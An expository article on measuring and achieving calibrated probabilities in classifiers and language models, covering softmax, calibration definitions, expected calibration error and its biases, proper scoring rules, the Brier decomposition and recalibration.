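# Calibration of probabilities from classifiers and from generative language models, and how to test it out of sample

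## What a calibrated probability is

A forecaster's probabilities are calibrated when events given an 80% chance happen about 80% of the time, events given a 30% chance happen about 30% of the time, and so on for every probability. Meteorologists worked with this idea long before machine learning existed. *Classifier Calibration*, a survey by Silva Filho, Song and colleagues (2021), reprints a table from 1920 that sorts 123 rain forecasts by their stated probability. Rain followed 8 of the 15 forecasts between 40% and 49%, which is 53%, so the forecasts in that range were a little low. Checking whether an 80% forecast is calibrated requires a long run of days with that forecast. A single dry day does not make the forecast wrong, as Britain's Met Office used to explain on its website.

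Classifiers and generative language models, which rely on the same arithmetic, now produce many such probabilities. A classifier assigns an input to one of a fixed list of classes, such as spam and not spam, or a hundred kinds of object in photographs, and usually gives a probability for each class. A generative language model writes text, so a reader who wants a probability has to get it from the model's internal calculations or from the text itself.

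### From scores to probabilities

A neural network that classifies ends in one raw score per class, the logit. A logit can be any number, positive or negative. To get probabilities, the network applies a function named softmax, which raises e to the power of each logit and divides each result by the sum of them all. If zₖ is the logit of class k, then

p(k) = exp(zₖ) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ)

where the sum runs over all classes. The results are positive and add up to 1. Only the gaps between logits matter, because adding the same amount to every logit cancels out in the division. With two classes the formula shrinks to 1 / (1 + exp(−z)), where z is the gap between the two logits and also the logarithm of the odds. A gap of 0 gives 50%, and a gap of 2 gives about 88%. The class with the highest logit is the prediction, and Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017), in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*,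 follow the usual practice of taking its softmax probability as the network's confidence.

A language model does the same thing over a much longer list. In *Speech and Language Processing*, Jurafsky and Martin (2026) define a language model as a system that assigns a probability to each possible next word, given the words so far. In practice, the model predicts tokens, which are words or pieces of words, from a fixed vocabulary. OpenAI's GPT-2 had about 50,000 tokens and Google's Gemma 3 has 262,000, according to *Tokenizer Myths and Where To Find Them* (2026). The more recent Solar Open 2 has 196,608, according to the *Solar Open 2 Technical Report* (2026). At every step, the network computes a logit for each token in its vocabulary, and softmax converts the logits into one probability distribution.

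The textbook chapter *Large Language Models* gives an example with a vocabulary of four words. After "So long and thanks for", the logits for "all", "the", "your" and "that" are 1.2, 0.9, 0.1 and −0.5, which softmax converts to probabilities of 0.44, 0.33, 0.15 and 0.08. The software then picks either the most likely word (greedy decoding) or a random word drawn with those probabilities (sampling). It adds the word to the text and runs the network again. In Jurafsky and Martin's example, "the" follows "all" with probability 0.77. The process repeats until the model produces a token that marks the end.

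A language model generates a paragraph-long answer in perhaps a hundred steps. Each step produces a probability distribution over the next token, not over answers to the user's question, and the same answer can begin with many different tokens. A classifier mostly avoids this problem because it chooses from a list of answers fixed in advance.

For both kinds of model, though, softmax outputs have the form of probabilities, but the formula doesn't tie them to how often anything happens. In the toy example, dividing all four logits by 0.5 before the softmax, a routine adjustment in text generation, raises the probability of "all" from 0.44 to 0.59 without any new information about the phrase. We need data on actual outcomes to tell whether either number is accurate.

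### What the definition requires

The simplest setting has one event that either happens or does not. Write f(X) for the probability that a model assigns on seeing input X, and let Y be 1 if the event happens and 0 if not. The model is calibrated if, for every value p that it outputs,

P(Y = 1 | f(X) = p) = p.

A model is calibrated if the event happens in a fraction p of the cases where the model outputs p. The condition to the right of the bar fixes the model's output but leaves the input free. Most of the argument in ICLR Blogposts' *What (and What Not) are Calibrated Probabilities Actually Useful for?* builds on this point. The days with a 70% rain forecast may be very different from each other, and the definition averages over all of them.

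*A Unifying Perspective on Probabilities as Model Predictions* (Höltgen, 2026) uses a definition of calibration for finite sets of events that does not require the predictions in a set to be equal. Predictions are calibrated on a set if they add up to the number of events that occur. For example, ten forecasts of a 0.3 chance of rain and ten of a 0.5 chance are calibrated together if it rains on eight of the twenty days. Calibration on a set therefore depends on how many of its events occur, not on which ones.

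With more than two classes there are several definitions, and they are not equally demanding. The most common in machine learning is confidence calibration, which looks only at the class the model picked. If Ŷ is that class and P̂ the probability attached to it, the requirement is

P(Y = Ŷ | P̂ = p) = p,

so that of 100 predictions with confidence 0.8, as Guo and colleagues put it, 80 should be correct. Full multiclass calibration (other names are joint, canonical and strong calibration) concerns the whole list of probabilities at once. For every list q that the model can output, and every class k,

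P(Y = k | f(X) = q) = qₖ.

If a model is calibrated across all classes jointly, the irises it rates 70% setosa, 10% versicolor and 20% virginica should contain the three species in those proportions. Classwise calibration is a weaker condition that checks the probability of each class separately.

The difference between the weakest and strongest versions of calibration can matter a good deal. A medical classifier might give each patient in a large group a 60% probability of a virus, 30% of an allergy and 10% of sepsis, when 60% of the group have a virus, 10% an allergy and 30% sepsis. The classifier passes the test of confidence calibration because its top answer is right 60% of the time. But a doctor who used it to order a blood test whenever the risk of sepsis exceeded 20% would order none, even though 30% of the patients have sepsis. *A comprehensive review of classifier probability calibration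 metrics* (2025) recommends attention to full calibration where unlikely outcomes have serious consequences, as they do here. The same concern applies to decision models, a type of model released since September 2026 that takes a text and a question with listed answers and returns a probability for each answer. Users may act on any of those probabilities, and *Jev thinks "I don't know", but doesn't say it* (2026) notes that confidence calibration does not test whether each of them has the right numerical meaning.

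Researchers use weaker versions of calibration because the full version is hard to check. A model that rounds its probabilities to tenths has 11 possible outputs with two classes, 1,001 with five, and 92,378 with ten, and each output needs enough cases to compare it with the observed outcomes. *Top-label calibration and multiclass-to-binary reductions* (2021) puts the practical limit at four or five classes. *On Computationally Efficient Multi-Class Calibration* (2024) proves that the number of cases needed grows exponentially with the number of classes, even just to distinguish a perfectly calibrated model from one that is far from calibrated.

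The weaker versions are manageable because both reduce to the two-outcome case, as *On the Usefulness of the Fit-on-the-Test View on Evaluating Calibration of Classifiers* (2022) points out. The event is "the prediction is correct" for confidence calibration and "the class is k" for classwise calibration. This is why the same measure, such as expected calibration error (the average gap between stated probability and observed frequency over groups of similar predictions), is used in all these settings. It also means that a claim of good calibration is of little use unless the reader knows which event it refers to.

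### Calibration and discrimination

An example in ICLR Blogposts distinguishes calibration from the ability to tell correct predictions from incorrect ones, which people often confuse with it. An image classifier is right on half of its images, and a confidence model estimates the probability that it is right on each one. A confidence model that outputs 0.5 for every image is perfectly calibrated, since the classifier is right half the time. Another outputs 0.8 for the half of the images where the classifier is 80% accurate and 0.2 for the half where it is 20% accurate, and it is also perfectly calibrated.

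Now suppose that a person will review the images the classifier is likely to get wrong. If we use the second confidence model and hand over every image with a confidence below 0.5, accuracy on the remaining images rises from 50% to 80%. The first model can't help us choose which images to hand over because it lacks discrimination, the ability to give higher probabilities to cases where the event happens than to cases where it does not.

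A model can also discriminate well and be badly calibrated. Suppose a third confidence model outputs 0.9 and 0.7 for the same two halves. Both numbers are too high, but they separate the images as well as 0.8 and 0.2 did. A user with labelled images, whose right answers are known, could find that a cut-off of 0.8 keeps the good half. Without labels, a user who wanted 80% accuracy and trusted the numbers would accept every image, because the outputs average 0.8, and would get 50%. Recalibration, which adjusts a finished model's probabilities with a function fitted on labelled data, could repair this model by mapping 0.9 to 0.8 and 0.7 to 0.2. It could not improve the model that always outputs 0.5, because that model's only output is already calibrated.

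Any model that always predicts the average rate of the event is calibrated by construction, as Gopalan and Hu (2025), in *Calibration through the Lens of Indistinguishability*, and Simeone (2026), in *Decision Making Needs Uncertainty Quantification [Lecture Notes]*, point out. A weather service could issue the yearly frequency of rain every morning and be perfectly calibrated. So good calibration on its own is rather weak evidence that a model's predictions use information about the individual case.

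The literature has sometimes confused calibration with discrimination. Guo and colleagues motivate calibration with a diagnostic network that should pass control to a doctor when its confidence is low. An ICLR Blogposts article objects that this task depends on telling likely errors from likely successes, which is discrimination. That seems right, but calibration still has a narrower benefit here, because it lets the hospital choose the cut-off without first collecting labelled cases.

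### What calibrated probabilities are useful for

Calibration is still useful for estimating average results without labels. If a calibrated confidence model outputs 0.6 for half of a new batch of images and 0.4 for the other half, the classifier will be right on about half the batch. We can also estimate the average of any loss that depends only on the prediction and on whether the event happens. If p is the predicted probability, the expected loss for each case is p times the loss if the event happens plus 1 − p times the loss if it does not, and the estimate is the average of these expected losses. On average, the loss that a decision-maker expects from the predictions equals the loss actually suffered, a property that *Efficient Calibration for Decision Making* (2025) calls "no surprises".

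Calibration also lets people calculate decision thresholds directly from the costs of errors. In Gopalan and Hu's example, carrying an umbrella on a dry day costs 0.1 and being without one in the rain costs 0.9. If the chance of rain is p, carrying the umbrella has an expected cost of 0.1 × (1 − p) and leaving it at home has an expected cost of 0.9 × p. These are equal at p = 0.1, so it makes sense to take the umbrella whenever the forecast is 10% or more. In general, the threshold is the cost of a false alarm divided by the combined cost of a false alarm and a miss. In an example from Silva Filho and colleagues, a false alarm costs four times as much as a miss, so the threshold is 0.8. If the costs change, people can recalculate the threshold with the same formula, whereas with a miscalibrated model they would have to search for a new one using labelled data.

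Simeone proves that acting this way is the best one can do with the predictions alone, if they are fully calibrated. The proof groups the cases by the model's output. Within each group the outcomes occur at the predicted rates, so the action that looks best according to the prediction also has the highest average payoff in that group. Since this holds in every group, no other rule that uses only the predictions can do better on average.

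The condition "sees only the predictions" matters in practice. Jessica Hullman (2024), in a blog post on calibration and decision-making, observes that organisations often keep a human expert in the loop because they expect the expert to know things that the model does not. Even if the model is well calibrated, a doctor who has talked to the patient may do better by also using what they learned than by relying on the model's probability alone.

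A calibrated model can also misestimate total losses when the stakes differ between cases. Suppose a bank has 100 small loans of $1,000 and 100 large ones of $100,000, a model gives every loan a 10% chance of default, and 5 small and 15 large loans default. The model is calibrated, with 20 defaults expected and 20 observed. But if each default loses the whole loan, the expected loss is $1.01 million and the actual loss is $1.505 million. Höltgen's theorem on forecasting total utility excludes such cases because it requires calibration separately on each set of cases with the same stakes, a stronger condition than the usual definition.

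Calibration guarantees nothing about a single case. Two calibrated models can give the same patient different risks, such as 20% from one that groups people by age and 40% from one that groups them by smoking habits. Neither is wrong, because each number is an average over a different group. Checking whether a probability is right for an individual case would require repeating that case many times, as ICLR Blogposts remarks about rain, where one would have to replay the same day. A model that is well calibrated overall can also be miscalibrated for a smaller group. Gopalan and Hu describe a disease model that is calibrated for patients in general but not for those with a certain medical history, who are too few to affect the overall figure much.

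All of these definitions average over a population of cases, so calibration depends on the population as well as the model. A constant 30% forecast of rain is perfectly calibrated where it rains on 30% of days, but poorly calibrated where it rains on 60%. Anyone who relies on a model's probabilities has to check them on new cases from the population where the model will be used, and again if that population changes (distribution shift).

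## How calibration error is measured

Measuring a model's calibration requires cases with known outcomes. A model is well calibrated if each probability it states matches how often the event happens when it states that probability, but most models hardly ever give exactly the same probability twice. Almost every method therefore pools cases with similar probabilities, and much of the disagreement among researchers is about how to pool them.

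### The reliability diagram and ECE

A reliability diagram plots a table like the 1920 one for rain forecasts. Guo and colleagues draw it by dividing the range from 0 to 1 into intervals of equal width, called bins, and sorting the predictions into them. For each bin, they plot the share of predictions that turned out right against the average stated probability. A calibrated model's points lie near the diagonal. A point below it means overconfidence, because the event happened less often than stated, and a point above it means underconfidence. The same model can be overconfident in one range and underconfident in another, as noted in ICLR Blogposts. The points don't show how many predictions each bin holds, so a large gap may come from only a handful, which is why many diagrams have a histogram underneath.

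Expected calibration error (ECE) condenses the diagram into one number, the average gap weighted by the number of cases:

ECE = Σ (n_b / n) × |o_b − p_b|

The sum is over the bins, where n_b is the number of cases in bin b, n is the total number of cases, o_b is the observed frequency in the bin, and p_b is the average stated probability in the bin. For high-risk uses, Guo and colleagues also define the maximum calibration error, the largest gap between o_b and p_b in any bin.

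Suppose a classifier makes 100 predictions and attaches only two different probabilities to them.

| Stated probability | Cases | Right | Observed frequency | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 60 | 48 | 0.80 | 0.10 |
| 0.6 | 40 | 26 | 0.65 | 0.05 |

ECE is 0.6 × 0.10 + 0.4 × 0.05 = 0.08, and the maximum calibration error is 0.10. The model is overconfident when it predicts 0.9 and slightly underconfident when it predicts 0.6. ECE uses absolute gaps, so these two errors add up instead of cancelling.

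### Proper scoring rules

ECE can only be computed over groups of predictions, whereas a scoring rule gives each prediction a penalty, which we can then average. The Brier score, one such rule, is the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, which is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. In the example, the penalty for a prediction of 0.9 is 0.01 when it is right and 0.81 when it is wrong, and the penalty for a prediction of 0.6 is 0.16 when it is right and 0.36 when it is wrong. The total is 48 × 0.01 + 12 × 0.81 + 26 × 0.16 + 14 × 0.36 = 19.4, so the average over 100 predictions is 0.194.

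A scoring rule is proper if forecasters get their best expected score by stating the probability they believe, and strictly proper if every other statement has a worse expected score. The Brier score is strictly proper. If a forecaster believes that the probability is q and states p, the expected penalty is

q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p² = (p − q)² + q(1 − q).

The last term does not depend on p, and (p − q)² is zero only when p = q.

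Some natural-looking scores fail this test. If the penalty were the absolute difference between probability and outcome, rather than the squared difference, a forecaster who believes 74% and states probability p would expect a penalty of 0.74 − 0.48p. This is lowest at p = 1, so the forecaster would do best to claim certainty. Such failures matter more now that some developers train language models with rewards built from the Brier score, because training pushes a model towards whatever answers earn the best score.

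The main alternative to the Brier score is log loss, the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to what happened. It is also strictly proper, and most neural classifiers minimise it in training. Guo and colleagues call it negative log likelihood. In the example it averages 0.588.

The Brier score and log loss differ most when predicted probabilities are close to 0 or 1. A wrong prediction made with 99% confidence gets a Brier score of 0.98 and a log loss of 4.6. At 99.99% confidence, the Brier score is still about 1, its maximum, but log loss doubles to 9.2, and it is infinite for a wrong prediction made with certainty. One confident mistake can therefore dominate an average log loss. The Brier score, however, is barely affected by errors about rare events. If an event happens once in 1,000 cases and a model always predicts a probability of one in 10,000, the expected Brier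 score is less than 0.1% worse than with the correct probability, while the expected log loss is about 18% worse. Log loss therefore seems the better choice for a model that screens for rare disasters.

*Evaluating probabilistic classifiers* (Dimitriadis, Gneiting and Jordan, 2020) lists the ordinary error rate among the proper scores, but not the strictly proper ones. Changing a probability affects the error rate only if the probability crosses one half, so a model can replace 0.55 with 0.99 without changing its error rate.

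### Splitting the Brier score

A Brier score of 0.194 is hard to interpret alone, because it mixes calibration with discrimination and with the difficulty of the task. A constant forecast of 0.5 for a fair coin is perfectly calibrated and still scores 0.25. The meteorologist Allan Murphy published a way to separate the parts in 1973. If o_k is the observed frequency among the cases with stated probability p_k, and ō is the overall frequency, then

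Brier = Σ (n_k / n)(p_k − o_k)² − Σ (n_k / n)(o_k − ō)² + ō(1 − ō).

The first sum is called reliability, the second resolution, and the last term uncertainty. In the example, 74 of the 100 predictions were right, so ō = 0.74, and the parts are

- reliability: 0.6 × 0.10² + 0.4 × 0.05² = 0.007
- resolution: 0.6 × 0.06² + 0.4 × 0.09² = 0.0054
- uncertainty: 0.74 × 0.26 = 0.1924

and 0.007 − 0.0054 + 0.1924 = 0.194.

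Reliability is the penalty for miscalibration. It squares the gaps used in ECE, and despite its name, a lower value is better. Resolution is the improvement from discrimination, and it grows as the groups' observed frequencies move away from the overall frequency. Here they are 0.80 and 0.65, both fairly close to 0.74, so the model's score improves little. Uncertainty, which depends on the cases and not on the model, is the score of a forecaster who always states the overall frequency, or base rate.

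The example model scores 0.194, slightly worse than the base-rate forecaster's 0.1924. It has some information about which predictions are right, but it loses more through miscalibration than it gains from that information. Replacing 0.9 with 0.80 and 0.6 with 0.65 would reduce the reliability term to zero and the score to 0.187. Log loss gives the same order, with 0.588 for the model, 0.573 for the base rate and 0.559 for the corrected probabilities.

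A real forecast can discriminate between outcomes and still score worse than the base rate because it is miscalibrated. Dimitriadis and colleagues compared four methods of forecasting rain a day ahead in Niamey, the capital of Niger, over 86 days in the summer of 2016. The European weather centre's ensemble of 52 simulations, which they call world-leading, had a Brier score of 0.266, worse than the 0.244 from always forecasting the base rate. Its discrimination, which was better than that of two of the other three methods, lowered its score by 0.044, but its miscalibration raised it by 0.066. A statistical model that used only past data did best, with a score of 0.206.

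The same comparison shows why ECE is not a strictly proper score. A forecaster who says 0.74 every time has an ECE of zero on these 100 cases, against 0.08 for the example model, without knowing anything about the individual cases. The problem is worse in small samples. Suppose a forecaster knows the true rates of the two groups, 0.80 and 0.65, and reports them on 100 new cases of the same kind. Their ECE would average about 0.05, because the observed frequencies would differ from the true rates by chance. Someone who always said 0.74 would average about 0.035, because all their cases would form a single group and chance could produce only one gap. The better-informed forecaster could lower their expected ECE by hiding what they know. ECE should therefore not be the only basis for choosing between models, and it makes sense to report a proper score next to it.

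### How bins and chance distort ECE

ECE also depends on the bins. If we put all 100 predictions from the worked example in a single bin, the average stated probability is 0.78 and the observed frequency is 0.74. ECE then falls from 0.08 to 0.04 because the model's overconfidence and underconfidence partly cancel.

Changing predictions by 0.001 can change ECE by almost one half, as in this extreme example adapted from *A Unifying Theory of Distance from Calibration* (Błasiok, Gopalan and colleagues, 2022). Half the emails are legitimate, and a filter gives each of them a 0.499 probability of being spam. The other half are spam and get 0.501. Without binning, ECE is 0.499, because each prediction is 0.499 away from the actual frequency of spam among the emails that received it. If the filter gave every email 0.5, ECE would be zero. With equal-width bins, the result depends on whether the number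 of bins is odd or even. An odd number puts both predictions in the middle bin, for an ECE of zero, while an even number separates them with a boundary at 0.5, for an ECE of about one half.

This problem also occurs with real data. For one of the Niamey methods, Dimitriadis and colleagues drew reliability diagrams with 9, 10 and 11 bins, and the three look drastically different. Kumar, Liang and Ma (2019), in *Verified Uncertainty Calibration*, recalibrated a classifier for ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, and measured its calibration on 25,000 images. With the usual 15 bins, they measured an error of about 0.02, but with finer bins they found that it was at least twice as large. They prove that, with unlimited data, binning can hide error but never add it, because predictions that are too high and too low cancel within a bin.

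Limited data causes an error in the opposite direction, making ECE too high. In a bin of m cases where the event has probability p, the observed frequency differs from p by chance, by about 0.8 × √(p(1 − p)/m) on average. ECE averages the absolute differences, so these chance gaps do not cancel out across bins. For a perfectly calibrated model with 15 bins of 20 cases each and probabilities near 0.7, the average gap in each bin is 0.8 × √(0.21/20), or about 0.08, so the expected ECE is also about 0.08. This is the same as the ECE of the miscalibrated model in the worked example. Halving this bias takes four times as many cases per bin.

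Roelofs, Cain and colleagues (2020), in *Mitigating Bias in Calibration Error Estimation*, measured the bias for realistic models. They fitted curves to the confidences and accuracies of ten image classifiers and generated artificial data from the curves, so they could compare the estimates with a known true calibration error. The usual ECE, with 15 equal-width bins, was most biased for perfectly calibrated models, where gaps between confidence and accuracy arise only by chance but still count as error. This bias can lead developers to choose the wrong recalibration method. When Roelofs and colleagues used the usual ECE to choose among three methods, they picked the best one for only three of the ten classifiers.

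Using too few bins hides real error, while using too many adds false error. Roelofs and colleagues found that the best number of bins grows with the sample, but it also depends on the true calibration curve, which nobody knows in advance. An ECE is therefore nearly uninterpretable unless it is reported with the number and type of bins and the number of cases. A significance test can assess whether a particular ECE is larger than chance would produce.

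### Equal-mass bins and bias correction

The simplest fix is to use equal-mass bins, whose boundaries are chosen so that every bin holds the same number of cases. Image classifiers often give most of their predictions a confidence close to 1, so equal-width bins put nearly everything in the top bin and leave the others almost empty. Equal-mass bins divide that crowded region more finely. Roelofs and colleagues found less bias with equal-mass bins on all three of their image collections. Equal-mass bins also make rankings of recalibration methods less sensitive to the number of bins. *Measuring Calibration in Deep Learning* (2019) compared rankings made with different numbers of bins and found an average rank correlation, which is 1 for identical rankings, of 0.59 with equal-mass bins and 0.37 with equal-width ones.

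Equal-mass bins don't remove the bias from chance, though. The 15 bins of 20 cases were already equal-mass. A debiased estimator deals with this by calculating how large a squared gap chance alone would produce in each bin and subtracting it. Kumar and colleagues take the method from meteorology. Their estimate of the squared calibration error is

Σ (n_b / n) × [(p_b − o_b)² − o_b(1 − o_b)/(n_b − 1)].

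Without the subtracted part, this is the reliability term of the Brier score. In the worked example, the 0.9 group has a squared gap of 0.01, of which chance accounts for 0.16/59, or 0.0027. The 0.6 group has a squared gap of 0.0025, but chance would produce about 0.0058, so its contribution is negative and its underconfidence may not be real. The total falls from 0.007 to 0.003, so more than half of the apparent miscalibration is what we would expect from noise in a sample of 100.

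For the perfectly calibrated model with 20 cases per bin, the corrected estimate averages zero, so it is sometimes negative even though a calibration error cannot be. Kumar and colleagues also prove that the correction reduces the number of cases needed for a good estimate, which grows with the square root of the number of bins rather than the number of bins itself. Their guarantee covers models that output a limited set of values. If a model's probabilities vary continuously, the correction removes the noise but cannot recover errors that cancel inside a bin.

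*T-Cal* (2022) gives another reason to correct the estimate. It constructs a miscalibrated model whose uncorrected estimate is lower on average than a calibrated model's, so a test based on the uncorrected estimate would tend to favor the miscalibrated model.

Roelofs and colleagues propose choosing the number of bins by starting with two equal-mass bins and adding more for as long as the observed frequency rises from each bin to the next. They reason that a sensible model should be right more often when it is more confident, so a dip probably means that the bins are too small. With this estimator they picked the best recalibration method for seven of the ten classifiers, compared with three for the usual ECE. Both this estimator and the debiased one did better than ordinary ECE. This one was the less biased of the two for realistic, somewhat miscalibrated models and the more biased for perfectly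 calibrated ones, so the choice between them depends on how well calibrated one expects the model to be.

### Reliability diagrams without chosen bins

Dimitriadis and colleagues use the same assumption, that higher stated probabilities should go with higher frequencies, to determine the bins of a reliability diagram from the data. They use isotonic regression, which fits the best curve that never decreases. The algorithm sorts the cases by stated probability and lists their outcomes as zeros and ones. Wherever a value is followed by a lower one, it merges the two into a block and replaces both with their average, and it repeats this until the values never decrease. For example, the outcomes 0, 1, 0, 1, 1 become 0, 0.5, 0.5, 1, 1.

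Each flat stretch of the resulting curve works as a bin, and its height is the observed frequency in that bin. For the European ensemble at Niamey, the algorithm merged all forecasts between about 17% and 38% into one stretch, where it rained on 12.5% of days. It merged those between about 40% and 81% into another, where it rained on 48%. The diagram shows overconfidence, and the long flat stretches also show weak discrimination, since it rained about as often after a forecast of 45% as after one of 80%. *Evaluating Probabilistic Classifiers* (2023) notes that machine learning researchers used isotonic regression for recalibration long before anyone used it for these diagrams.

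This method removes the arbitrary choice of bins, so two people with the same data get the same diagram. It also gives a better way to split the Brier score. Murphy's formula is exact only when all cases in a group share the same stated probability, which is often untrue of bins. Dimitriadis and colleagues instead define miscalibration as the score of the original forecasts minus the score of the isotonic ones, and discrimination as the base-rate score minus the isotonic score. This split is always exact, its parts are never negative, and it works for log loss or any other proper score. In the worked example it gives the same 0.007 and 0.0054 as Murphy's formula.

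The algorithm fits the curve to the same outcomes used to judge it, so even a perfectly calibrated model will usually show some miscalibration in a finite sample. Dimitriadis and colleagues therefore add a band around the diagonal. They simulate outcomes as if the stated probabilities were right, redraw the curve many times, and mark the range that contains 90% of the simulated values at each point. Parts of the real curve outside the band are hard to explain by chance. The calculation assumes that the cases are independent, which may be false for consecutive days of weather or for many questions about the same document.

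### Distance from calibration and smooth ECE

None of these repairs removes the jump in the spam example, where a change of 0.001 moved ECE by one half. Błasiok and colleagues argue that researchers had proposed many measures without first saying what they should approximate. They propose the distance from calibration, which is the smallest average absolute difference between the model's predictions and those of any perfectly calibrated predictor for the same cases. The spam filter is 0.001 away from a calibrated filter that always predicts 0.5, so its distance is 0.001. In the worked example, moving 0.9 to 0.80 and 0.6 to 0.65 calibrates the predictions and changes them by 0.08 on average, so the distance is at most 0.08. Without binning, ECE is never smaller than the distance, but it can be hundreds of times larger, as in the spam example.

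We can't compute the distance to the nearest calibrated predictor exactly from predictions and outcomes alone. That predictor might use the inputs to give different predictions to two cases that originally received the same one, and a list of predictions and outcomes doesn't contain the inputs. Błasiok and colleagues prove that if d is the smallest distance compatible with such a list, the true distance can be as large as some multiple of √d, but never above 4√d. For d = 0.0001, that upper limit is 0.04. *The Importance of Being Smoothly Calibrated* (2026) describes smooth calibration error as essentially the best possible estimate under this limit. It is defined like ECE, except that the errors of neighbouring predictions must get similar weights, so opposite errors at 0.499 and 0.501 nearly cancel. It always lies between half of d and twice d.

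Błasiok and colleagues suggest adding the bin width to ECE when using ordinary bins. With 15 equal-width bins, an ECE of 0.02 becomes 0.087 (0.02 + 1/15), and apart from sampling error the model is at most that far from calibration. The added term is large, but it prevents anyone from getting a low score by using a few wide bins.

Błasiok and Nakkiran (2024), in *Smooth ECE*, offer a version that has its own diagram. They think binned ECE is popular partly because people can read it directly off a reliability diagram, which was not true of the better measures. Smooth ECE replaces bins with a moving average. At every point on the scale from 0 to 1, it averages the differences between outcomes and predictions for nearby cases, with weights that fall off in a bell curve. It then adds up the absolute values of these averages, giving more weight to regions with many predictions.

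The width of the bell curve serves the same purpose as the bin width, but the user doesn't set it. A wider curve never increases the error, so the software searches for the width that equals the error. For the spam filter, the two are equal at about 0.02, which is much closer to the true distance of 0.001 than the exact ECE of 0.499. In Błasiok and Nakkiran's illustration, a model with a 15-bin ECE of 0.161 has a smooth ECE of 0.138, with an uncertainty of 0.016 from resampling the data.

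Smooth ECE avoids arbitrary bins and sudden jumps. It still adds up absolute values, so chance pushes it upwards in small samples, and like ECE it is zero for a model that always states the base rate. *Reassessing How to Compare and Improve the Calibration of Machine Learning Models* (2024) objects that smooth ECE diagrams leave out sharpness, roughly the part of a proper score that calibration does not cover. When it compared two recalibration methods on these diagrams, the trade-off between them was hard to see. *A comprehensive review of classifier probability calibration metrics* lists a different measure, also called smooth ECE, whose width its inventors set to 0.01 by trial.

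*How Flawed Is ECE?* (Chidambaram, Lee and colleagues, 2024) describes ECE as by far the most common measure in the literature, even after years of criticism. With thousands of cases, equal-mass bins and a bias correction, ECE can be a reasonable summary.

### More than two possible answers

So far we have considered one event that either happens or does not. To measure full calibration over several classes, we can pool only cases with similar probabilities for every class. If we round the probabilities to tenths and want 20 cases for each possible list of probabilities, we need about 20,000 labelled cases for five classes and 1.8 million for ten. Even 20 cases per list is few enough to produce a false gap of 0.08, as shown above. Real predictions cluster on some lists, which helps a little, but the number of cases needed still grows exponentially with the number of classes.

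Most studies therefore measure only the top answer. Kumar and colleagues observe that even papers that propose recalibration methods for many classes often test only that. This choice can change which method appears better. They cite work that measured each class separately and found that temperature scaling, which divides all logits by one number, did worse than a method that adjusts each class separately. Temperature scaling had done better when only the top answer was measured.

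Kiyani, Hassani and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Decision Making with Partially Calibrated Forecasts*, show that full calibration is often more than a user needs. A weaker condition, decision calibration, covers only the errors that affect a given set of decisions and remains feasible with many classes. They prove that when decision calibration holds, the best policy for guarding against the worst case is to act as if the probabilities were correct.

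Proper scores also avoid the sample problem, because they need no pooling. Log loss works unchanged for any number of classes. The Brier score becomes the sum of the squared differences over all classes, which for two classes is twice the figure used above, so scores from different papers may not be directly comparable. The earlier medical classifier was right about the virus (60%) but swapped the rates of allergy and sepsis (10% and 30%). Its ECE on the top answer is zero, but its expected Brier score over all three classes is 0.62, compared with 0.54 for the true rates, and its expected log loss is 1.12, compared with 0.90. In practice nobody knows the true rates, so we cannot tell from a score of 0.62 alone whether the classifier is miscalibrated or the patients are hard to diagnose. But if another model scores 0.54 on the same patients, its probabilities are better, even though the two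 have the same ECE.

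## How classifiers come to give calibrated probabilities

A classifier learns by adjusting its parameters to reduce a loss, which measures its errors on labelled training cases. Training with a proper scoring rule such as log loss gives calibrated probabilities for some classifiers but not others, even though the true probability has the best expected score under such a rule. Logistic regression is a simple example that helps explain why.

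### Logistic regression

Logistic regression multiplies each input by a coefficient and adds up the results and a constant (the intercept) to get a logit z. It then converts the logit into a probability, p = 1 / (1 + exp(−z)). Fitting the model means finding the coefficients that give the lowest total log loss on the training data.

For a case with outcome y, the log loss is ln(1 + exp(z)) − yz, and its slope with respect to z is p − y. A coefficient changes z in proportion to its input x, so the slope with respect to that coefficient is (p − y)x. At the minimum, these slopes add up to zero over all training cases, which gives one equation for each input j:

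Σᵢ (yᵢ − pᵢ) xᵢⱼ = 0

The intercept acts like the coefficient of an input that is always 1, so its equation is Σᵢ (yᵢ − pᵢ) = 0, which means the predictions add up to the number of events. If 120 of 1,000 patients in the training data have a disease, the average prediction across all 1,000 is exactly 12%, the base rate. The same holds for any group with its own yes-or-no input. If one input is 1 for smokers and 0 for everyone else, and 60 of the smokers have the disease, the smokers' predictions add up to 60.

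This is weaker than calibration, because the errors cancel over all patients and over smokers but need not cancel over the patients who get a prediction of 30%, for example.

The equations also hold only for the training cases. Even for a simple model, the base rate in a sample of 1,000 patients will typically differ from the population rate by about one percentage point. A model with many inputs can have much larger errors. If some combination of inputs separates the two classes perfectly in the training data, larger coefficients always reduce the loss, and the predictions approach 0 and 1. The equations then hold because every difference y − p is close to zero. The model will still misclassify some new cases, and it will give the wrong class a probability near 1 when it does.

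A third problem, which remains even with unlimited data, is that the model may be unable to fit the true probabilities. *When Does Optimizing a Proper Loss Yield Calibration?* (Błasiok, Gopalan and colleagues, 2023) gives an example with a single input x and two equally common classes. Cases without the event have values of x spread evenly from −3 to 1, and cases with the event from −1 to 3. The event never happens below −1, happens half the time between −1 and 1, and always happens above 1. The true probability therefore rises in steps, but logistic regression can only produce a smooth S-shaped curve. The best curve has a coefficient of about 1.45. It predicts 67% at x = 0.5, where the true probability is 50%, and about 81% on either side of x = 1, where the true probability jumps from 50% to 100%.

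The intercept guarantees that the average prediction in this example is 50%. With a coefficient of zero, logistic regression would predict 50% for every case and be perfectly calibrated, but the miscalibrated curve has a lower log loss. As Błasiok and colleagues point out, logistic regression is not always well calibrated, although the user guide of scikit-learn, a popular machine learning library, has described it as well calibrated by default because it optimises log loss directly.

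### When minimising a proper loss is enough

According to the same paper, a model is perfectly calibrated if and only if no single function κ lowers its expected loss when we replace every output v with κ(v). This holds for any strictly proper loss.

The proof groups cases by their output v. If the event happens in a fraction r of the cases in a group, a strictly proper loss is lowest for that group when the prediction is r. Replacing v with r therefore lowers the loss in any group where the two differ, and no replacement can help if they are equal in every group. In the previous section's worked example, replacing 0.9 with 0.80 and 0.6 with 0.65 lowered the Brier score by 0.007, which was possible only because the model was miscalibrated.

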